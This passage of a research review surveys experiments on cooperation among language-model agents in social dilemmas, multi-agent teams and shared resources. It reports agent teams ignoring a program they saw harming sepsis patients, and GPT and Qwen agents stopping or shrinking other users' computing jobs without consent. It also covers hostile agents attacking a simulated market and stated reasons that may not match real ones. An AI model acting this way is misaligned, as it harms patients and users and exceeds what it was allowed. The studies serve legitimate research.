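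| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 | 10.6 |

The last five rows cover reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that such models often fail to sustain cooperation. The clearest case is o1-mini, which usually avoided the group with sanctions and whose contributions collapsed over time. But o3-mini at medium effort always chose the group with sanctions and never free-rode.

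With more reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed more and earned less. At high effort, it earned less than the 40 tokens it would have had if nobody had contributed or sanctioned anyone. As in some human experiments, the cooperation rate was a poor measure of welfare. However, the high-effort result and the o1-preview result each come from a single run.

The models in this experiment used sanctions differently from people. Every model rewarded more than it punished, whereas participants in the human experiment this design was based on punished 1.66 times for every reward. Because every game offered a group with sanctions, the results don't show whether offering one raised or lowered contributions.

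*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado) also found less cooperation among reasoning models across six games. But *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that punishment can support cooperation alongside other mechanisms. Its agents harvest a shared resource, see how their peers are doing, vote on a norm and may punish others at a loss to themselves. Cooperation could develop under several language models, though some sustained it much better than others. Since the agents could also learn from one another and vote, punishment may explain only part of the cooperation.

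### Contracts and mediators

Peer punishment requires an agent to give up something to discipline another. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested four families of mechanisms that don't:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80 percent chance of another round.
- **Reputation:** players change partners each round but see a partner's record.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator choose for them, and they know its rule in advance.
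- **Contracts:** players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

Suppose a mediator in the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the partner delegates, delegating yields 3, defecting 1 and cooperating 0. If the partner doesn't delegate, delegating yields the same as defecting. A player therefore never does worse by delegating than by cooperating or defecting. A contract can require a lone defector to compensate the partner, which solves the dilemma in the same way as the first section's restitution rule. In *CoopEval*, the agents themselves proposed mediators and contracts and then voted on them.

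Six models played each other in four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, a Trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, and the player who named it also takes $2 from the other. Tewolde and colleagues scaled the payoffs so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. They also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more.

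| Mechanism | Average payoff, all six models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models almost always defected, including those that did not use reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most games. But the prompts told every agent to maximise its own points, which partly explains the defection. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which mechanisms get self-interested agents to cooperate than about how selfish the models are by default.

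Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all support cooperation among rational players. But universal defection remains an equilibrium, so the large differences in the table come from how the agents used the mechanisms. With reputations, agents cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record, so a good record brought little reward.

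The agents did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their contracts made cooperation a safe choice in 94 percent of cases in the public goods game and 81 percent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Trust game, they did so in 50 to 67 percent of cases for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached 83 percent. Mediators were less reliable in the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma than in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust game.

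The benefits also varied between models. With contracts, GPT-4o earned 0.45, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.56, GPT-5.2 and a small Qwen model earned about 0.8 each, and the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash earned more than 1. Earnings above 1 are possible because contracts move points between players. Tewolde and colleagues note that Claude was sometimes too generous.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) also found mediation the most effective of eight conditions, which included contracts, reputation and costly sanctions. Ng and Shen simulated a market in which 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, could take a partner's goods without delivering their own. When they added hostile agents and refined those agents' instructions, the strongest attack cut the honest agents' gains by 13.3 percent but did not destroy the market.

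In both experiments, a program observed every action and carried out the mediator's decisions and the contracts without error. Outside a simulation, a contract, like a fine, requires somebody to detect a breach and collect the payment.

### Agents that share a goal

Agents can also fail as a group without any conflict of interest. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95 percent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between patient safety and lower costs.

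Teams gave safety less weight than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. But on the task of building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others' gaps were 12 to 17 points.

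Team members tested the finished sepsis program less often, and when they saw that it was harming patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem or leave it to someone else. Controlling for these differences reduced the gap from 24 points to 4 on average. Each agent had instructions to build one part of the program and mostly kept to that part. The agents gained nothing by neglecting safety, so this isn't free-riding.

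Neither a group chat nor mutual review reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either. Appointing one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a lead with a written safety specification from the manager. This brought the team's choice closer to the one a single agent would make, but didn't remove the conflict between safety and cost.

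### One agent per user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied a situation closer to a social dilemma, in which agents serve different users who share a limited resource. It compared teams that had one agent per user against a coordinator, which was a single agent serving all the users. The table gives results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

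| Shared resource | Coordinator, Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 | Team that can talk, Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 / 32 | 30 / 12 |
| Queue for software changes | 92 / 93 | 81 / 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84 / 74 | 71 / 65 |

In a fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and bookings, the coordinator met a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

Greed explains little of this. When the teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. Agents arranging bookings often completed an order before reading a message about another user's needs. A fine on defection would not have fixed either problem.

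GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Yet runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it. Banning interference could therefore lower the total, though it would protect users whose jobs the agents stop or shrink.

The remedies that worked addressed the particular failure. A team lead with instructions to rank jobs by value helped teams share the computing budget, and with four or eight users the teams outperformed the coordinator. In the clinic, clearer instructions about urgent patients raised Opus 5's success rate from 71 to 95 percent. A lead made almost no difference to group bookings. When an agent could not complete an order until it had read its messages, 73 percent of Opus 5's previously failed runs succeeded, compared with 46 percent when the researchers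 reran them without that change.

### Imitation, calculation or wording

People contribute less over time and respond strongly to punishment, but Teo's agents did neither. This is evidence against a simple account in which language models copy how people play because they learn from human text. The agents may instead recall a general lesson about a type of game. Teo's largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, as the textbook theory of repeated games suggests. But when the game had a fixed end, the model almost never cut its contribution in the last round, even when the prompt announced that round. Gupta and colleagues left payoffs out of their prompts partly because familiar games may lead a model to repeat strategies from its training text.

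Explicit calculation fits the reasoning models' behavior better. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Calculation also fits the results of *CoopEval*, where agents defected when defecting gave them a higher payoff and mostly cooperated once contracts or mediators had changed the incentives. However, a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and calculation doesn't explain why agents would punish contributors in the first round.

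Wording also affects behaviour, but more in some models than in others. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold their game as a community project, o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69 to 46 percent in a single run, while Llama's behaviour barely changed. Even irrelevant text can have an effect. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) studied groups of four GPT-6 Sol agents, which did best when about a third of the agents took part in a task. Reasoning helped them less when all four saw the same incidental subject line than when each saw a different one.

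Copies of one model can also make the same calculation at the same time. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared warning led AI agents to keep avoiding a road that stayed less crowded. More than half of the 240 human participants averaged under 60 minutes of travel, but no agent did. A planner who sends one message to thousands of similar agents may therefore get the same response from all of them, whereas people's varied reactions would partly cancel out.

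The punishment results are the least informative about current AI because they come from Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, which all date from 2024 or early 2025. *CoopEval* used models from late 2025, apart from GPT-4o and the small Qwen model. The failures in *Worse Together* occurred with much newer models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The results also do not change steadily with capability. Teo's largest model reversed the smaller models' targeting, and Mythos Preview had both the largest and the smallest safety gap, depending on the task. A planner would have to test a mechanism on the models it will govern, in groups of realistic size and with several wordings of the same rule.
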